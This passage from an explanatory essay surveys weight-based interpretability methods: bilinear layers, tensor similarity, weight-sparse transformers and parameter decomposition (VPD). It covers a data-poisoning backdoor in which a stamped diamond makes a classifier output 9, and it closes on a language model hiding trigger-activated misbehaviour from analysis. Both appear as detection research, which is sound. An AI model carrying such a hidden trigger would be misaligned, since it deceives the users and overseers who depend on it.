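The same near-linearity made it easy to visualize what the network had learned. The researchers took the third layer's strongest eigenvectors for each digit and traced them back to the pixels as if the first two layers were linear. The top positive eigenvector usually looked like a typical example of the digit, and the second showed its most prominent stroke. For the digit 5, the negative eigenvectors showed a stroke that would close the top and turn the 5 into a 9. Pearce and colleagues interpreted a single-layer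 network in much the same way, but here the interpreted layer came after two nearly linear ones.

The network needs its nonlinearity, because a linear model reached only 23%. But one bilinear layer reached 83.8%, 1.6 points less than three layers. That figure is hard to reconcile with the project page, where Dooms and colleagues describe SVHN as a dataset that single-layer models can't solve. The task hardly required the network to build features in one layer and multiply them again in the next, so the experiment doesn't show whether ODT would produce a readable result for a network that did. The researchers expect deeper models to be harder to interpret for this reason.

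Even a readable decomposition doesn't always give a short explanation of a decision. In one image, a 3 looked rather like a 9, and the feature with the largest positive effect was one for the digit 9. The network still answered 3, because many other features, each with a small negative effect, together lowered the score for 9.

It is still useful to learn from the weights that a three-layer network does most of its nonlinear computation in one layer. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that the boundaries between layers needn't match the boundaries between steps of a computation, because the same computation can often be spread over more layers or done in fewer. They propose looking for ways to restructure a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes, and preferring the most concise faithful explanation. The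 first three steps of ODT restructure a network in this way.

### Comparing two networks by their weights

An explanation that restructures a network has to be checked against the original. Comparing outputs tests only the inputs someone tries, and comparing weights directly can fail even for simple units. For example, the bilinear units (1·a + 0·b)(0·a + 1·b) and (0·a + 1·b)(1·a + 0·b) both compute ab, but their weights, listed in order, are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

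Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues designed tensor similarity to avoid this problem. It is the cosine similarity between two networks' full tables of weights, after averaging entries that differ only in the order of their inputs. For two bilinear units with directions l, r and l′, r′, the comparison is

(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′)

The first term pairs the directions in their original order, and the second swaps them. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. Comparing either unit with itself also gives 1, so the similarity is 1, as it should be.

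For deeper networks, the full tables would be too large, so the comparison works upwards from the input. At each layer, it produces a Gram matrix of the overlaps between each hidden unit of one network and each hidden unit of the other. At the next layer, it uses this matrix in place of the ordinary dot product. After the last layer, summing the diagonal gives the overlap between the whole networks, and dividing by their sizes gives a similarity between −1 and 1.

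They weight the entries so that, in theory, the result is the average agreement between the two networks' outputs on random inputs, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution. The measure therefore needs no dataset, but it still depends on the choice of inputs. For an image classifier, these random inputs are images of noise. Two networks could differ a lot on noise and hardly at all on photographs, or the reverse.

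The similarity measure has a further limitation for deep networks. Averaging over every order of the inputs would require the full table, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average within each layer instead. A similarity of 1 still guarantees that two networks compute the same function up to a positive scale factor, but networks that compute the same function can now have a similarity below 1. Suppose a first layer computes a², b² and ab. One second layer multiplies a² by b², and another squares ab. Both networks output a²b² on every input, yet the layer-by-layer procedure for bilinear layers gives them a similarity of 0. Unlike in the single-layer case, a correct explanation could therefore fail the test because it groups the multiplications differently from the original network.

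### What tensor similarity detected

Three of the four experiments used single-layer networks. In the first, the researchers trained an SVHN classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed 9 and put it back. Networks often lose abilities they are no longer trained on, so the part responsible for 9 should have changed when 9 was removed and again when it returned. The tensor similarity for the 9 output alone showed both changes. After 9 was removed, the network resembled those from before 9 was added and had almost no similarity to those trained with it. Comparing the outputs or the raw weights gave a much weaker signal.

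The second was the backdoor that made a classifier label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. The researchers stamped the diamond on 10% of the training images. The attack then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. To measure how clearly each method separated the networks saved before the backdoor from those saved after it, they took the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them:

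| method | separation |
|---|---|
| outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| raw weights | 0.15 |
| tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did best among the methods that don't require knowing the trigger, although its lead over the raw weights was modest for the whole network. It also needed earlier, clean versions of the same network for comparison, which an investigator with only the finished model would not have. Even with those versions, a low similarity would show that something about 9 had changed but would not reveal the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular components.

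In the third experiment, a bilinear layer learned addition modulo 113. Like the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, it first memorised its training examples and only later got new ones right. Comparing networks saved at different times showed three distinct periods: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. The weights kept reorganising after accuracy on new examples had reached 100%, and the Fourier frequencies settled only near the end of training, so a network saved when it first reached 100% would not yet contain the final algorithm.

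The last experiment tested a small language model with two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 2.9 million parameters. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which isn't a polynomial, so the model used bilinear attention instead. Each head calculates two raw attention scores for every pair of tokens and multiplies them. Without softmax, a pair's score doesn't depend on the other tokens in the text, which removes one of the main obstacles to reading attention from the weights.

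The researchers compared 101 versions of the model saved during training. Tensor similarity divided them into several periods with sharp transitions, while the other measures distinguished only the earliest versions from the rest. The model's ability to predict common word sequences kept changing through most of training, which is consistent with the tensor similarity result. But nobody knew in advance which changes should appear, so this result is harder to judge than the backdoor result. The model is also small, so it gives limited support to the claim that the method scales to language models.

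### The performance of bilinear transformers

This approach depends on people being willing to train such networks. The MLP layers are not the main difficulty. Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear layers reached the same loss as those with the usual gated layers when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. Dooms and colleagues estimated that transformers with bilinear layers need about 6% more data to reach the same loss.

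Making attention bilinear is a larger change. In an informal test with language models of about 500 million parameters, replacing the gated MLPs with bilinear ones made almost no difference to how quickly the models reached a loss of 3.0. A model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of data. It also had about 10% more parameters, because each head needs a second pair of matrices to calculate its second score. The comparison assumed every model took the same time per step, but in practice softmax attention ran much faster because its code is specially optimised. Allowing for these uncertainties, the experimenter estimated that bilinear attention was between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

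Smaller models did much worse with bilinear attention. The disadvantage might shrink with scale, but the training settings had been tuned for softmax models of the smaller size, which would produce the same pattern. Nobody has yet reported experiments at several sizes that would distinguish between these explanations.

Bilinear attention can also be rearranged so that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. With heads of 128 dimensions, the rearranged form takes less computation for texts of more than about 16,000 tokens. However, bilinear attention has less flexible attention patterns.

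Converting an existing model to bilinear layers would avoid training one from scratch. The gated layers in many open models use the function x·sigmoid(βx) with β = 1. At β = 0, the function is x/2, and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues made this change to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it further on about 400 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the 3 trillion used in its original training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than before. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues reached the same loss whether they switched β to 0 at once or lowered it gradually.

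This is an encouraging way to get larger bilinear models with little compute. But the converted model still had softmax attention, so ODT and tensor similarity wouldn't apply to the whole model. Findings about the converted model also may not hold for the original, because the extra training changed the weights.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Even a fully bilinear network could store features in superposition. The directions that ODT finds in each hidden space are perpendicular, so ODT, like SVD, can't separate overlapping features. Training a network with very few nonzero weights addresses this problem more directly.

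In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but more mildly, with one in four nonzero.

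Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the big advantage is certainty that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights. Weights that are zero clearly cause no interference, but a nonzero weight between two neurons that each have several meanings still could. Gao and colleagues also report that some concepts, especially in harder tasks, remain spread over several nodes that also do other things.

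To study how the models did specific tasks, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average activation and adjusted the selection to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low. At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

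### Closing a string and counting brackets

One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote.
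3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the current position, where it determines which quotation mark comes next.

These neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses about a fifth of those connections. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without any examples of the task. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied in detail, and they chose all three because the circuits looked simple. In practice, finding the circuits required task data, so this is weight-based analysis in the broad sense.

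A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should fail to recognise long nested lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The model did fail on them. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error, and it did make the model close a flat list with two brackets. Lengthening nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

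This is good evidence, because the researchers used the weights to make a prediction about inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit. The evidence for the circuits in general is less secure. Removing a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the nodes matter. But fixing everything else at its average puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the search may pick whatever works best in that state. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computation. Gao and colleagues had also warned that their test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

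### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of the extra computation comes from problems that might be fixed, such as the many neurons that die during training. But Gao and colleagues think these models will probably never be nearly as efficient as dense ones, and they say training a frontier model this way won't be feasible.

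Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability. This approach has not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quote instead of a double one. A similar test on when to end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the approach reintroduces dictionaries, because each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations.

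### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain what a weight does for one task, but the weight may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a single weight in an MLP layer has one short description that holds across ordinary text. They set the weight to zero and noted where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used those places to write up to 100 candidate rules, each a short piece of Python code such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

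To score a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied and removed it everywhere else, then kept it only where the rule didn't apply. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and keeping it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves a rise of 0.0009, the other places account for 10%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens.

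They tested the model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The strictest test used ten new samples of text and required the average score to be reliably high:

| model | passed on the original text | passed on one new sample | passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
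| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the columns. By either set of figures, sparse weights were much easier to describe than dense ones, and most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text. The four models ranked the same no matter which of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 points.

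Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have no simple description, but the rules were also limited. Nearly all of them used only the current token or its immediate neighbours, and none tracked information such as whether a string is still open, which a model needs in order to close it. Weights with a larger effect on the loss passed more often, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models did.

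One neuron responded mainly to numbers. Its nine nonzero input weights had separate descriptions, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so they gave more detail than the label "detects digits". But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, such descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. Someone who knows that a weight matters on the word "import" still has to follow its connections to find out what the network does with it.

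## Splitting a trained network's weights into components

Most trained networks are neither bilinear nor sparse, and few of their individual weights have a short description. Parameter decomposition leaves such a network unchanged and writes its weights as a sum of components, each of which can involve many weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) requires that the components add up to the network's weights, that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each be as simple as possible, meaning it occupies few layers and few directions within them.

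If any of these requirements is dropped, a useless decomposition can meet the rest. The whole network, treated as one component, adds up to the right weights and is the only component needed on any input, but it isn't simple. A neuron-by-neuron list also adds up to the right weights, but it is very long, and many of the neurons have several meanings. Braun and colleagues hope for a decomposition between these two. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold that fact, even if it is spread over several layers, and removing that component should change nothing on inputs that don't use the fact.

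The triangle of features shows how this differs from SVD. Its three directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the columns of a 2-by-3 matrix, which we can write as

W = f₁e₁ᵀ + f₂e₂ᵀ + f₃e₃ᵀ

where e₁ᵀ picks out the strength of feature 1, and so on. If only feature 1 is present, the second and third pieces multiply the input by zero, and we can delete them. SVD has only two pieces to offer, and at least two of the three features need both.

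Both versions add up to the same matrix, so we can't choose between them from the weights alone. The three-piece version is better because features usually occur one at a time, which is a fact about the inputs. Parameter decomposition therefore needs data, and is weight-based only in the broad sense.

### From full copies to rank-one parts

The method that Braun and colleagues proposed, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gives each component its own value for every weight in the network. It processes each batch of inputs as follows:

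1. Estimate from gradients how much each component affects the output.
2. Add up the components with the highest estimates, and run the network with only those.
3. Adjust the components to bring the output closer to the original network's.

One further loss keeps the sum of all the components close to the original weights, and another shrinks the singular values of the active components so that each has few directions.

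They tested the method on three toy models whose correct decomposition they knew. One was the network from "Toy Models of Superposition", where the method found one component per feature. The other two computed more nonlinear functions than they had neurons, one in a single layer and the other across several, and the method found a component for each function. In all three, the components were correct up to a small error.

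*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why this would not work on larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Someone has to choose the number of active components in advance, and the method fails if that number is much too high or too low. Gradients can also be a poor guide to importance. For example, if an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to the scores barely affects the output. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even though removing the scores entirely would have a large effect.

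Their replacement method splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. Each has the form uvᵀ, like one term of an SVD, so it takes the input's dot product with v and outputs that multiple of u. A subcomponent of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to specify, while the full matrix has 589,824. As in the triangle example, there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions.

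To avoid gradients, they train a second network to predict how much the original network needs each part on each input. This prediction, the causal importance g, runs from 0 to 1. They then multiply each part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on. A part with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on, and one with g = 0.4 stays between 0.4 and 1. Training penalises any change this causes in the output, and it also penalises high values of g. If g is too low for a part that the network needs, the random masks damage the output. If g is too high for a part that the network doesn't need, the penalty brings it down.

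This stochastic version solved all three earlier toy models and two harder ones that the attribution-based version struggled with. But each part lies in a single matrix, so someone has to group the parts of any computation that spans several layers. In the toy models, it was obvious which parts belonged together. Later work applied the stochastic version to a small transformer trained on a toy version of induction, where it picked out the induction heads, and to one layer of GPT-2 small.

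### Why parts must be removable in any combination

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They call the new version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It mainly changes the definition of a part the network does not need.

Suppose that on some input, part C adds 2 to an output, part A adds 3 and part B subtracts 3:

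| A | B | output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 |
| off | off | 2 |
| off | on | −1 |
| on | off | 5 |

Removing only A or only B changes the output by 3, so VPD should count both as needed, even though removing them together leaves the output unchanged. Parts are unneeded only if the output stays the same when we remove any combination of them, fully or partially.

The stricter test is useful even though A and B really do cancel, because the weaker test accepts explanations that have nothing to do with the network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how to construct one. For each training input, they invent a component that produces the right output on that input, and declare it needed only there. They then add a component that makes the total equal the original weights, and declare it never needed. Keeping only the needed component gives a perfect output on every training input, but the result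 is a lookup table that anyone could write without examining the network's weights. The stricter test rejects it, because switching on components invented for other inputs would ruin the output.

The stricter test should also make it possible to combine explanations of single inputs, which could in principle build up into an explanation of a whole behaviour. If parts 1 and 2 explain the output on one input, and parts 3 and 4 explain it on another, a network made of all four should give about the right output on both. Parts 3 and 4 aren't needed on the first input, so including them doesn't make the output there wrong.

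### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks rarely come close to the worst combination. Suppose 500 unneeded parts each add 0.01 to an output and another 500 each subtract 0.01, so that they cancel. Random masks typically move the output by about 0.09, while keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones moves it by 5.

VPD therefore trains with both random masks and masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as it can within the limits set by g. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without these adversarial masks, they could afterwards find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

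The example with 1,000 parts also shows how an adversary can be too strong. In a network with superposition, unused features always cause a little interference, and an adversary that can choose any settings could add it up into something large. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to count these parts as unneeded, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same settings for every text in a batch. It then has to find faults that affect many texts and can't exploit accidental noise in a single one.

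### The five losses

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

1. the change in the model's output under the adversary's masks
2. the change in its output under random masks
3. the predicted importances, added up over all parts
4. an extra penalty on parts that the model needs often
5. the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts

The first two use KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The difference in the fifth is never exactly zero, so VPD treats the remainder for each matrix as an extra component and assumes it is never needed. The adversary can switch this component on or off like any other unneeded component.

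A rank-one part can still do two unrelated jobs, and the fourth loss discourages this. Suppose a matrix reads one thing along v and another along w, and writes its output for both along u. One part can do both jobs, since uvᵀ + uwᵀ = u(v + w)ᵀ. If the two jobs never occur together, the third loss doesn't favour splitting them, because the model needs one part at a time either way. The fourth loss does, because it multiplies the number of times the model needs a part, s, by log₂(1 + s). A merged part needed 8 times in a batch has a penalty of 8 × log₂9, or about 25, while two separate parts needed 4 times each have a combined penalty of about 19. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss partly because they had noticed parts that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the direction the part reads and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

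VPD also changes the network that predicts the importances. In the stochastic version, each part had its own tiny predictor, which received only a measure of how strongly the input matched that part. VPD uses a single transformer that takes in activations from the whole model at every position in the text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Claims about which parts the model needs on a given input now come from a large network that nobody has interpreted. This doesn't invalidate the parts, since anyone can check a prediction by removing the parts it labels unneeded.

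### Splitting a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, and left the embedding and unembedding alone. The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but used about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of these at each position in a text. SVD of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 parts, with no particular reason to expect that the model could do without most of them on a given input.

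Using rank-one parts made this feasible. Storing all 38,912 parts takes about 121 million numbers. If each part had been as large as the full set of 28 million weights, storing them would have taken about 1.1 trillion.

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones are on. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the model itself had reached the same loss:

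| parts switched on | loss | share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So the parts that the model supposedly needs, on their own, perform about as well as the model did after an eighth of its training or less. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so the gap in loss is smaller than that fraction suggests. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaced 24 matrices at once. The models are so different that this comparison is only a rough guide.

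The results against the adversary are more worrying. The more steps it gets to improve its masks, the further the model's predictions move from the original:

| adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, then, the adversary has found a set of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal makes the model far worse than that uniform one. Many of those parts are therefore needed by the definition that motivated VPD.

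Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a decomposition doesn't need to be perfectly robust, because some of the damage may come from harmless interference adding up. They suggest it is good enough if it withstands the removals people would actually want to make, such as deleting all the parts related to biology. This standard is reasonable for editing a model but weaker than the original requirement. They admit they don't know how robust explanations must be before they can be combined, and they think a better decomposition could withstand much more than this one.

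### Do the parts have clear meanings?

A language model judged whether VPD's parts have clear meanings. It was given a set of texts on which the target model needed a certain part, plus one intruder on which it didn't, and had to pick out the intruder. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's parts scored about as well as features from transcoders trained in the usual way. They scored much lower when the small importances were included. Ignoring the small importances seems fair, because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

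### The comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative for MLP layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained both per-layer and cross-layer ones on the same model. When they replaced all four MLPs at once, the loss rose less with VPD than with the transcoders for the same number of active parts or features. This was true whether they counted active items per matrix, per MLP or by the total number of parameters involved.

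But VPD trains on the model's final output, and these transcoders had trained to match each layer's activations. For a fairer test, the researchers trained more transcoders on the final output. They then had to decide what a transcoder in a later layer should take as its input. It could be the residual stream from the original model, or the stream that contains the errors of the earlier transcoders. They tried both, and they also trained transcoders one layer at a time. The table shows the rise in loss:

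| method | tested as trained | tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| transcoders, original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| transcoders, stream with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

In the third row, the first figure is for replacing a single MLP and the second for replacing all four, so the second test is harder.

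VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders train on the same objective, and the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they trained for. VPD's advantage is that it does about equally well in every test. A transcoder that works only when the earlier transcoders make their usual errors has learned to correct those errors, which the original MLP never does, so it describes the MLP poorly even if its loss is low.

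This is a good argument against transcoders trained on the final output, but a weaker one against the more common kind, which are trained on each layer's activations. VPD also had an advantage because its masks expose it to many kinds of partial replacement during training, including some that resemble all three tests, while each transcoder was trained under only one set of conditions. A transcoder trained under a mixture of conditions might also be more consistent. All these results come from one small model and from the team that developed VPD.

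### Room for more parts

VPD seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Across four decompositions with between half and four times the original number of components available, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them at least once per million tokens. The number needed per input and the accuracy also changed little. With transcoders, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size.

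We have reason to expect this result. Bushnaq and colleagues had pointed out in the 2025 paper that cutting a needed part in half raises the importance penalty, because the network then needs both halves. Replacing a part with narrower versions for different inputs doesn't help either. The unneeded versions have to be harmless when switched on, but they all write in similar directions, so switching them on would make the output too large.

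A second test is less convincing than its result suggests. The researchers compared small and large versions of each method and found that 57% of items in the small version had more than one close match in the large one for per-layer transcoders, against 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's parts generally matched poorly between versions, which would lower its percentage because parts with no close match still count in the total.

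The same problem shows up when only the random seed changes. For each item from one run, the researchers found the most similar item in another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

| method | average similarity |
|---|---|
| per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD, direction read | 0.52 |
| VPD, direction written | 0.48 |
| per-layer transcoders, trained on output | 0.44 |
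| cross-layer transcoders, trained on output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole part | 0.28 |

These figures are well above those for untrained parts, which were 0.13 for the directions and 0.01 for whole parts. Even so, two runs of VPD would give rather different lists of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful ways to split a network. If so, we should be careful about calling any single part a mechanism of the network, because another run might divide the same computation differently.

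### A six-part circuit that leaves out most of the computation

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, the researchers kept the parts fixed and searched for the smallest set that still produced this prediction. When the set only had to work with everything else removed, they found a circuit of six parts with an appealing explanation. Four carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", with the help of attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely.

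They then repeated the search with an adversary that could switch the remaining parts on and off, and this time they needed 150 parts:

| circuit | probability of "her", circuit only | probability of "her", with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts are enough to produce the answer, and they even work on "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the model does, which counts against them as an explanation of the model. They also leave out the parts that suppress other predictions. The larger circuit is incomplete too, since the adversary can still reduce the probability from 0.586 to 0.443, and nobody has worked out what all 150 parts do.

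The small circuit for "The prince lost" also has six parts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his". They take this as a sign that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the research on circuits has the same weakness, because it tests a circuit by removing everything else in one particular way. Gao and colleagues searched for circuits in weight-sparse transformers like this, holding every node outside the circuit at its average. The princess example suggests that an explanation with a dozen nodes, though much easier to read than one with 150 parts, may be short because the test was easy.

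### One attention behaviour spread over several heads

VPD treats attention matrices like any others, so its parts don't have to stay within one head. The score that a head gives to an earlier position depends on a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. If we write both the query matrix and the key matrix as sums of parts, the score becomes a sum over pairs of parts:

score = Σ (v_c · x)(u_c · R u_d)(v_d · x′)

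c is a part of the query matrix, d is a part of the key matrix, and x and x′ are the inputs at the current and earlier positions. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The middle factor depends only on the weights and this distance, so we can calculate it without running the model. Layer 1, the second of the four layers, uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts. That makes 720 pairs for each head, a manageable number compared with the billions of token pairs in a full QK table.

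In this layer, one pair of parts, a query part and a key part, favours nearby positions in several heads at once, including one that gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Researchers usually call such a head a previous-token head and attribute the behaviour to that head rather than to parts shared across heads. The model needs the query part on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference.

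This is strong evidence that the behaviour is spread over several heads, because the prediction came from the weights and the ablation confirmed it. The heads seem to copy somewhat different information from the recent tokens, but the evidence for that is weak. The parts in this pair are needed almost all the time, so this tests whether VPD can find a general rule about distance, but not whether it can find a computation the model uses only occasionally.

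### Editing one part by hand

If each part has one job, editing a part should change how the network does that job. Six parts in one MLP matrix respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and much less to the same character elsewhere. Replacing the direction that one of these parts writes with the direction for the token "o" made the model tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

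Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by adding a small trained matrix. They trained the LoRA versions to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave other predictions alone. With 10 training examples, LoRA did less damage on nearby text than the hand edit but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it did less damage on both.

The hand edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning worked better when there was enough data. Hand edits may be most promising for behaviours with few labelled examples. The comparison isn't quite independent of VPD, since the researchers used the emoticon part to find LoRA's training examples. They also say they picked emoticons because the model had convenient parts for them, so the experiment doesn't show how often such an edit would be possible.

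### What the parts don't explain

A list of parts doesn't show how they work together. If two parts feed the same neuron, the effect of one can depend on the other because the neuron is nonlinear. To trace a computation, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate gradients between parts on a particular input. The resulting graph shows which parts influenced which, but nobody could compute the output from it. It also has the weaknesses of gradients that the stochastic version avoided when choosing the parts. A preliminary analysis suggests that the parts interact more simply than they might have, which the researchers call encouraging but far from definitive.

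It is also unclear whether the parts are simple in the right way. Rank and frequency are stand-ins for simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Their method for grouping parts into larger components uses how often the model needs them together, but it only compares parts at the same position in the text. It could miss the connection between the query and key parts of an induction head, which may operate at different positions. They found most parts clear enough on their own and rarely used the groups.

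Scaling up is another open problem. The 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and VPD has several settings that need careful tuning. If the importance penalty is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many parts are active at once. One proposed way to reduce the compute is to decompose a model using only the kind of text one wants to study, which would find the parts relevant to that text and ignore the rest.

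VPD depends on data even without that option, though the option makes the dependence more obvious. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase that doesn't appear in the text VPD uses. The weights responsible are still somewhere in the sum, which is an advantage over a transcoder, which might never learn the behaviour. But those weights don't affect the output on any of that text, so training does nothing to gather them into one part. They could end up scattered among parts that do other things, or among the thousands that never seem to be needed.
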